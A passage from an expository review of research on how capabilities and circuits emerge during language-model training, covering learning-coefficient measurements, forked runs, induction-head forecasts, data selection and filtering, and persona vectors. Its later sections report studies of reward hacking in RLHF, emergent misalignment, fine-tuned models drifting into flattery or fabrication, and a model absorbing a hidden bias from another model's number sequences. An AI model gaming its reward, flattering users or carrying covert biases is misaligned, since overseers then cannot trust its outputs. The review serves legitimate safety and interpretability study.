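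Other methods supported the idea. Early in training, one first-layer head helped predict one set of multigrams, but by the end it mostly affected predictions of closing brackets, as did a second-layer head. When the researchers blocked the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to that second-layer head, predictions of nested brackets got worse, and this effect appeared at about the time the first-layer heads seemed to change roles. By the end of training, blocking the signal made little difference to predictions of brackets that weren't nested. Here the LLC led the researchers to a mechanism nobody had described, which partly answers the complaint that its stages only match known events.

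### Susceptibilities and patterning

A researcher must choose a kind of text to compute a refined LLC. *Structural Inference* (2025) uses a finer measurement, the susceptibility, which estimates how a component would respond if the training data changed slightly. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

For an attention head C and a token y in a context x, the susceptibility is

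χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

where ΔL is the rise in the total loss L as the walk moves the head's parameters, ℓ is the loss on that token, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. This shows how the average of ΔL would change if the token counted slightly more in training, without any retraining. A model with 16 heads has 16 susceptibilities for every token, and researchers can look for tokens with similar patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) does this for 780,000 tokens in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and finds clusters for sentence openings, mathematics and code, among many others. Half of the clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in the 70-million-parameter model, according to Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*.

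Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse, to choose training data that will produce a desired internal change. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, dh a small change in how much each token counts, and dμ the resulting change in the components, then

dμ = χ dh

To get a chosen dμ, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes as close as possible to the target.

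They first tried to control induction heads in the 3-million-parameter model. The second main pattern in its susceptibilities linked the induction circuit to text that repeats an earlier pair of tokens. The researchers weighted the tokens most strongly associated with this pattern by 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the loss, and trained four models at each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than usual and became stronger, and models trained with a weight of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two.

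This shows that reweighting the data can control when the circuit forms, which isn't surprising, because induction heads are useful only when text repeats. All the data weights came from susceptibilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simpler rule, such as ignoring every repeated pair, would work as well. Removing the induction patterns also affected how the model responded to numbers and parts of words.

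In the second experiment, a harder test, small transformers had to decide whether the brackets in a sequence were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. A model could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Testing it on the missing sequences showed which rule it had learned.

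According to the theory, when two solutions have equal loss, training should favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. They added more examples of this kind to the data, all of which had the same answer under both rules, and trained 100 models on each version of the data.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing sequences |
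|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| Extra sequences that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| Extra sequences that are almost equal in number | 49.7% |

Models that count brackets score near zero on this test, while models that check nesting score nearly 100 per cent. The almost-nested sequences, which were valid except for two extra closing brackets at the end, made all 100 models count. They also raised the LLC of nesting models and barely changed the LLC of counting models, as the researchers intended.

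The almost-equal sequences shifted models towards nesting, also as intended, but for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had designed them to raise the LLC of counting models. Instead, the LLC fell in all the models they measured, and it fell most in those that checked nesting. They suggest this happened because the method assumes tiny changes in the data and theirs were too large. The experiment is still some of the best evidence for the programme, because they chose the data to get a particular result and got it, but the method didn't correctly predict how one of the two changes would work.

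### A Bayesian theory and gradient descent

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They replace the loss with regret, how far the average reward falls short of the best possible. They prove that a Bayesian learner faces the same trade-off, now between regret and the LLC, provided that no sequence of actions earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This condition holds, for example, when actions have no random effects and the model can represent an optimal strategy.

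They tested the prediction on a 15-layer convolutional network that guided a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In one set-up, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random position in the rest. The network first moved the mouse up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then guided the mouse reliably to the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally, it took the mouse straight to the cheese. The regret fell sharply and the LLC rose at both changes, as predicted. The grid has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

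During the final stage, however, the LLC drifted down in every run while the network's behaviour stayed nearly the same. The network may have been finding simpler ways to carry out the same strategy.

The most basic objection is that none of these networks learned by Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over all parameter settings and can shift it to a distant setting as soon as the evidence favours that one. Gradient descent holds one setting at a time and changes it in small steps, so it may stay at a solution because there is no easy path to a better one. Also, the n in the free-energy formula counts examples, and there is no agreed way to convert training steps into that number.

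Elliott and colleagues accept that the relationship is an open problem, but reply that the Bayesian theory is an idealised model, which is useful if its predictions about real training are correct. Wang and Murfet also call the correspondence a hypothesis, and count their own results as evidence for it. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) found some direct evidence in small autoencoders, where Bayesian inference and gradient descent both switched rapidly between solutions.

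Other theories of training also predict plateaus and sudden drops, so the stages alone aren't enough to show that the Bayesian account is right. The rising LLC is more specific evidence, but a network that learns something new will often become more complex whichever theory is right. The bracket experiment is a better test, because it changed which solution the models reached even though both solutions fitted every training example. If the Bayesian theory describes gradient descent badly, the LLC could still be a useful measurement, but there would be less reason to treat the flat points in its curve as the boundaries between stages.

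## Predicting and changing what a model learns

Most studies of emergence, with exceptions such as Wang and Murfet's work with brackets, explain training runs that have already finished. Researchers have to intervene in training to find out what caused a mechanism or to produce one on purpose, and to forecast one they have to commit to a prediction before they know the outcome.

### What forked runs can show

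Forked runs continue training from the same checkpoint with a single difference between them. Unlike ablating an attention head in a finished model, they can help show whether the model needed that head to learn something else, and they can be used to study a mechanism that never formed.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, used forks to find out why some small models lose the ability to form induction heads. Dong trained 70-million-parameter Pythia models on plain text, then mixed in passages of repeated tokens, which reward copying. When the repeated passages were introduced immediately, induction heads formed after about 500 steps. When they were introduced after 3,600 steps of plain text, no induction heads formed in the next 4,400 steps. Validation loss fell smoothly throughout, so the problem was not visible in the loss curve.

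Dong then took six models that had waited too long and continued training each of them in four ways.

| Weights that Dong reset before continuing | Models that formed induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Queries and keys | 6 of 6 |
| Values and outputs | 0 of 6 |
| All attention weights | 6 of 6 |

Each model's four continuations shared the same training history up to the fork, so the obstacle was evidently in the queries and keys, which determine where heads attend. Ablation could not have revealed this obstacle, because these models had no induction heads to ablate. Pythia forms induction heads in ordinary pretraining without such help, so the deadline may be specific to this set-up, which used far less text per step.

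Forks can also differ by chance. Barez and colleagues describe how Frankle and colleagues (2020) measured this by continuing from the same checkpoint with different random noise. They then looked at the loss along the straight line between the two resulting sets of parameters:

L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂), for α from 0 to 1

Two networks are "linearly mode connected" if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Forks from very early checkpoints may end up in separate basins, while forks from later ones tend to be connected. A difference between two early forks is therefore weak evidence about its cause unless it recurs in several pairs.

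A barrier on this line suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two networks work differently. For example, a network that multiplies its input by p and then by q computes the same function at p = q = 1 as at p = q = −1, but halfway between these settings both weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Barez and colleagues add that two networks without a barrier between them may still use different mechanisms.

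### Suppressing syntactic attention

One of the most informative interventions on a realistic model involves syntactic attention in BERT-Base, a 12-layer masked language model. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained the model with three random seeds. Some of its attention heads learn to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. To measure this, the researchers used the attention patterns to guess each word's parent in the syntax tree and counted how often the guess was right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair.

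The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The syntactic score spiked at the start of this drop, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later in the drop. This order suggests that the attention structure led to the grammatical ability, but across seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at predicting words or judging grammar. Earlier researchers had found that pruning such heads from a finished model did more damage than pruning others, but a network can depend on a head only because its other parts have adapted to it.

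Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of attention between related words)

The sum includes the highest attention weight between each pair of related words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. The researchers fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, before testing it.

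| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppression throughout training removed both the spike in syntactic attention and the sharp rise in BLiMP accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. That is a little too strong, since the suppressed models scored 67 per cent on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50, and the researchers themselves say that the models represented some of the grammar in other ways. Part of the loss in accuracy may also have occurred because the penalty discourages the model from attending to words that are often the most informative, which would deprive it of useful information even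 if specialised heads were unimportant.

Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar either, and it made word prediction much worse. Some of this structure therefore seems necessary, but promoting more of it did not help.

The suppressed models also had an earlier drop in loss, at about step 6,000, that ordinary models did not have. Chen and colleagues think the models were learning another strategy, one that depends less on how close words are and that syntactic attention normally crowds out. To test this, they lifted the penalty at different steps. These runs resemble forks of the suppressed run, but the main comparisons are not forks because the penalty applied from the first step.

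Lifting the penalty at step 3,000 made syntactic attention form sooner than usual and more strongly. Lifting it much later produced no spike in syntactic attention. Lifting it around step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was forming, produced the worst models. A researcher with only the finished models could not have discovered that the timing mattered.

The gain from brief suppression is less impressive, since a loss of 1.75 is only slightly better than 1.77. The researchers had also picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at this point, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

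### Forecasts that need no mechanism

Language models memorise some passages in their training data, which is a problem if a passage contains someone's home address. In 2023, a team led by Stella Biderman tried to forecast, before a large model had finished training, whether it would memorise a particular passage. They compared forecasts based on smaller, fully trained models with forecasts based on early checkpoints of the large model.

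They argued that such forecasts should aim for high recall, where recall is the share of memorised passages that the forecast catches. If a model will memorise 100 private passages and a forecast flags 60 of them, its recall is 60 per cent, and the developers will train an expensive model that can leak the other 40. A false alarm only makes them abandon a cheap trial run. The position paper by Biderman and colleagues reports that the early checkpoints gave better forecasts than the smaller finished models. This supports studying training history, but the forecast only requires checking what a checkpoint can already reproduce, without knowing how it stores the passages.

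In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when abilities emerge. A small model that scores at chance on a task may do better after fine-tuning on examples of it, so fine-tuning moves the point of emergence towards weaker models. They measured how the size of this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and fitted a curve that they call an "emergence law". Using this curve and only small models, they could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing.

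Abahana and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to write answers that score highly with a reward model trained on people's judgements. They compared successive checkpoints and sorted the changes into four kinds. Two of these are reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality users would see falls, and collapse, in which both fall.

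Barez and colleagues then tried to predict reward hacking from measurements such as how uncertain the reward model was, how far the language model had drifted from its starting behaviour and how varied its answers were. They report an area under the ROC curve of 0.82. Given a random case that led to reward hacking and a random one that didn't, the predictor rates the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is useful for deciding which runs to inspect, but probably not accurate enough to stop a run automatically.

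Memorisation, the emergence law and reward hacking are quite different things to predict, but none of the forecasts depends on a known circuit or feature. Researchers needed only trial and error with smaller models or earlier checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues would still count the forecasts as progress, since prediction is the first of their three signs of understanding.

### Dating a circuit in advance

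Barez and colleagues complain that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings is retrospective. The researchers who measured grokking needed the finished network to know which frequencies to keep. Chen and colleagues knew to watch syntactic attention because others had found it in finished BERT models, though they didn't rely on their own finished models. The complaint therefore applies mainly to forecasts based on mechanisms. Forecasts of loss or memorisation can be made in advance because they don't require anyone to identify a mechanism first.

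Dong's paper, a preprint from July 2026, is a serious attempt to do better. An induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and Dong uses the date at which the first of these appears to forecast the date of the other. The method has four steps:

1. At each public checkpoint, find the head that attends most strongly to the previous token, and the head that does induction best on repeated random tokens.
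2. For each of the two, estimate the step at which its attention score first passes 0.5, by interpolating between checkpoints.
3. Divide the induction date by the previous-token date in five Pythia models, and fit one ratio to them all.
4. Fix that ratio, and multiply it by the previous-token date in a new model.

The fitted ratio was 1.241, so if the previous-token head passes 0.5 at step 800, induction should follow at about step 993. On six models not used in the fitting, every forecast was within 25 per cent of the measured step, the limit Dong had set beforehand, and the median error was 5 per cent. Forecasts based on 200 random heads were off by 42.5 per cent, so the choice of head matters. In OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and different training data, the ratio was 1.244.

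This answers part of the criticism, because Dong fixed the constant and the standard for success before scoring the new models. But the new models had all finished training years earlier, and five of the six were Pythia models trained on a version of the same text with duplicates removed. A useful baseline for those five would be the induction date of the matching model trained on the original text.

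The warning is also short, at 193 steps in the example, while Pythia's nearest checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000. Both dates would then be interpolated between those two checkpoints, which makes an error of 5 per cent look more precise than the data allow. With other thresholds and ways of interpolating, the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13 per cent. Dong also tried a version that uses a single attention score at step 512, which gives a longer warning but had a median error of 12.8 per cent.

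Dong derives the form of the ratio from a theory that compares a circuit to a crystal. Suppose a circuit has K parts that must all fall into place in the same attempt, and each does so with probability e^−β. Then the chance of success in one attempt is e^−βK, and the average wait is proportional to e^βK. The wait for one part alone is proportional to e^β, so

ratio = e^(β(K − 1))

For induction, Dong takes K to be 2, which makes β about 0.22.

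The theory assumes that, before the circuit forms, training noise mixes the parameters so thoroughly that the circuit's chance of forming at the next step doesn't depend on how long the network has already trained. Dong says this is unproved for transformers. In Dong's toy networks, the times before the circuit formed came close to this pattern on hard tasks, but on easy tasks every run took nearly the same time.

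Pythia's induction heads look more like the easy case. With β at 0.22, each part would form in about four attempts out of five, so its formation would not be a rare event. And if waiting times were so random, forecasts for single runs would often be badly wrong. Dong replies that a run that is slow to form one part tends to be slow to form the next, so the variation cancels out in the ratio. That may be true, but then the accuracy of the forecasts isn't evidence for the assumption. The ratio of 1.24 is better treated as a regularity in these models, whatever its explanation.

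So far, these forecasts cover only induction, in models of up to about a billion parameters. Researchers wouldn't know which early attention head to time for an ability whose mechanism nobody has worked out.

### Choosing data by its effect on a circuit

Research on how mechanisms emerge can help improve a model's performance by guiding the choice of training data. If researchers know which examples help a useful circuit form, they can train the model on those examples first and perhaps get a better model for the same budget.

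Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, rank training examples by their effect on a single head. They use influence functions, which estimate what would happen if an example counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on example z, f measures how well the head does its job, and H describes the curvature of the loss. All three involve only the head's own parameters. Suppose the head has one parameter, the loss on an example has a slope of −2, f has a slope of 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is then −(−2 × 3)/4 = 1.5, so giving this example more weight would strengthen the head.

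They tested the ranking by retraining Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters through the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had almost no effect. But all the models ended up with similar induction scores, and the heads continued to develop even when they ignored 95 per cent of the examples during the transition. The influential examples therefore affect how fast the circuit forms much more than whether it forms.

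Those examples were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, code and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model describe the patterns and write programs that generate more text of the same kind. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the interval by 10 to 16 per cent in all four model sizes.

Knowing what induction heads do was enough to control when they form, without influence functions. They are useful only when text repeats, so repetitive text is the first thing one would try. Dong used repeated passages, without ranking examples, and could start the formation of induction heads at a chosen step in 10 runs out of 10. Finding the right amount took some trial and error. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads formed in none of 12 runs when repeated passages made up 26 per cent of the mix or less, and in four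 of five runs at 28 per cent. Ranking examples could be more valuable for a circuit whose ideal training text isn't obvious.

In *What Should Data Teach?* (September 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues used the ranking to improve a whole model. They divided the induction circuit into recording, matching and copying parts, much as Singh and colleagues had. They first trained a 350-million-parameter model, then ranked texts by their influence on its matching components at a checkpoint where the circuit was still forming.

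They then trained two models with 1.485 billion parameters each on the same 100 billion tokens, with the same starting parameters and settings. One model received the texts in an ordinary order. The other started with 1.2 billion tokens of selected text and then continued in the ordinary way. The selected text began with examples that exercise recording and matching together, followed by examples chosen for matching.

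| Tokens seen | Perplexity, ordinary order | Perplexity, selected texts first |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 12.656 | 12.602 |
| 82 billion | 12.604 | 12.550 |
| 100 billion | 12.558 | 12.503 |

The reordered model's final perplexity was 0.4 per cent lower than the other's. It reached the other's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens, 18 per cent fewer than the other was trained on, but perplexity was hardly changing by then, so even a tiny advantage corresponds to billions of tokens. Still, an advantage from the first 1.2 per cent of training lasted to the end. With only one run of each kind at this length, we can't tell how much two runs would differ by chance. In shorter runs of 3 billion tokens, the reordered model was better with all three seeds, by 1.0 to 1.6 per cent.

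Some of the other comparisons test whether knowing about the circuit helped. After 1.2 billion tokens, perplexity was 2.6 per cent lower with texts ranked at a checkpoint where the circuit was still forming than with texts ranked at one where it had finished forming. This is direct evidence that following the mechanism through training is useful, though it again comes from one run of each kind.

The order of the selected texts mattered less. In a 160-million-parameter model, the researchers' preferred order beat a random mixture of the same texts by only 0.2 per cent overall and did slightly worse on web pages. They had to choose the length of the special phase by trial and error, testing 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2 billion tokens, and 1.2 billion gave the best result.

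These comparisons show that one circuit-based choice can be better than another. To show that the circuit was needed at all, Chen, Cheng and colleagues would have to do better than a simple rule that anyone could apply, such as starting with the most repetitive text in each subject area.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out

Filtering the training data can also prevent a model from learning something, whereas methods that try to remove knowledge after training may only hide it. In the Deep Ignorance project, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, filtering the data differently for each model. The filters removed text related to knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons. Barez and colleagues report that the filtered models did not acquire this knowledge and that restoring it by fine-tuning was difficult.

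This filtering is one of the clearest successes in changing what a model learns. The researchers needed to know which documents contained the information, but not how the model stores facts. Studying the mechanism might help explain why filtering is harder to undo than later removal, but the researchers could measure that difference without explaining it.

A follow-up by Rathi and Radford (2026) makes more use of a model's internals. They filter single tokens instead of whole documents, and use sparse autoencoders to label the tokens that low-compute classifiers then learn to recognise. This removed the unwanted ability with less damage to useful ones, and worked better in larger models across a hundredfold range of sizes. Good labels from people might have worked as well as the autoencoders' labels, though they would probably have cost much more.

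Filtering has side effects that are hard to foresee. Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that deleting some people's personal information from the training data can make a model memorise more of what remains about others. A developer who tested only for the deleted information would think the filter had worked. Understanding how models come to memorise passages might help developers foresee such effects, because whether a model memorises one passage depends on similar passages elsewhere in the data.

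A model that lacks certain knowledge may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested their ordinary 100-billion-token model on 11,997 facts, giving it a choice of two answers for each. For 2,220 of them, it chose the wrong answer unaided but clearly preferred the right one when the prompt included the relevant passage. The facts were harmless, but a filtered model could presumably use information from a hazardous document in the same way.

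Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets developers decide in advance which parameters may learn from examples of a chosen concept, so that the resulting computation ends up in one known region that they can later switch off. This avoids the difficulty of finding a mechanism after it has formed, but developers still have to check that nothing important leaked into the rest of the network.

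### Character traits during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model for one purpose can change its character in ways nobody intended. For example, it may start flattering users or making things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) track such changes with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. Their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It produces examples that show the trait and examples that don't, and subtracts one set of average activations from the other:

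v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To measure how far fine-tuning has moved the model along this direction, they can compute

shift = (h_after − h_before) · v / ‖v‖

where h is the average activation on a fixed set of prompts. If v is (3, 4) and fine-tuning moves the average activation from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the shift is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5, or 2.2. Barez and colleagues report that these shifts correlate strongly with the changes in character that appear in the model's answers.

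Researchers can also use the vectors to prevent fine-tuning from producing an unwanted trait. Before fine-tuning, they can compute how strongly each training example points along the trait's vector, and set aside those likely to cause it. During fine-tuning, they can add the vector to the activations, then remove it afterwards. Pushing a model towards flattery in this way can help prevent it from learning to flatter. If the added vector already supplies the flattering tone in the training examples, gradient descent is less likely to build that tone into the parameters.

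Black-box methods could do some of this. Developers could have another model read the training examples for flattery, or fine-tune on several datasets and keep the best result. A persona vector might take less compute, and it could catch examples that look innocent. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model picked up a hidden bias from another model's number sequences, which would look harmless to a reader. Unlike the black-box methods, preventative steering requires access to the activations. But developers need only a direction that works, and don't have to know which heads or MLPs produce flattery or how the direction came to exist. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction found with one model or kind of text may fail with another, and that adding it may affect several features at once.

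Researchers can also use persona features to predict whether fine-tuning will cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model misbehave much more widely. This is one of the few cases where an internal measurement predicts a result that matters for safety. It avoids the main difficulty of forecasting in pretraining because fine-tuning starts from a model whose features researchers can already identify.

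Reinforcement learning poses a harder problem, because the model usually writes its own training text during training. Researchers can't screen that text in advance, so they would have to repeat their measurements throughout the run. The diagnostics that Abahana and colleagues used describe the model's answers and the reward model, but don't identify a mechanism. Elliott and colleagues followed an internal quantity, the LLC, through reinforcement learning, but in a small network that guided a mouse to cheese. A study that combined the two approaches would follow a known feature or circuit through the reinforcement learning of a language model and test whether it changes before reward hacking appears.

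Barez and colleagues outline how developers might use such measurements during a training run. Developers would choose a quantity to monitor at each checkpoint, and decide in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the quantity leaves it. If it did, they might change the data and resume from an earlier checkpoint, then keep testing in case the unwanted behaviour returned. Persona vectors provide a version of each step for fine-tuning, but according to Barez and colleagues, nobody has published a system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.
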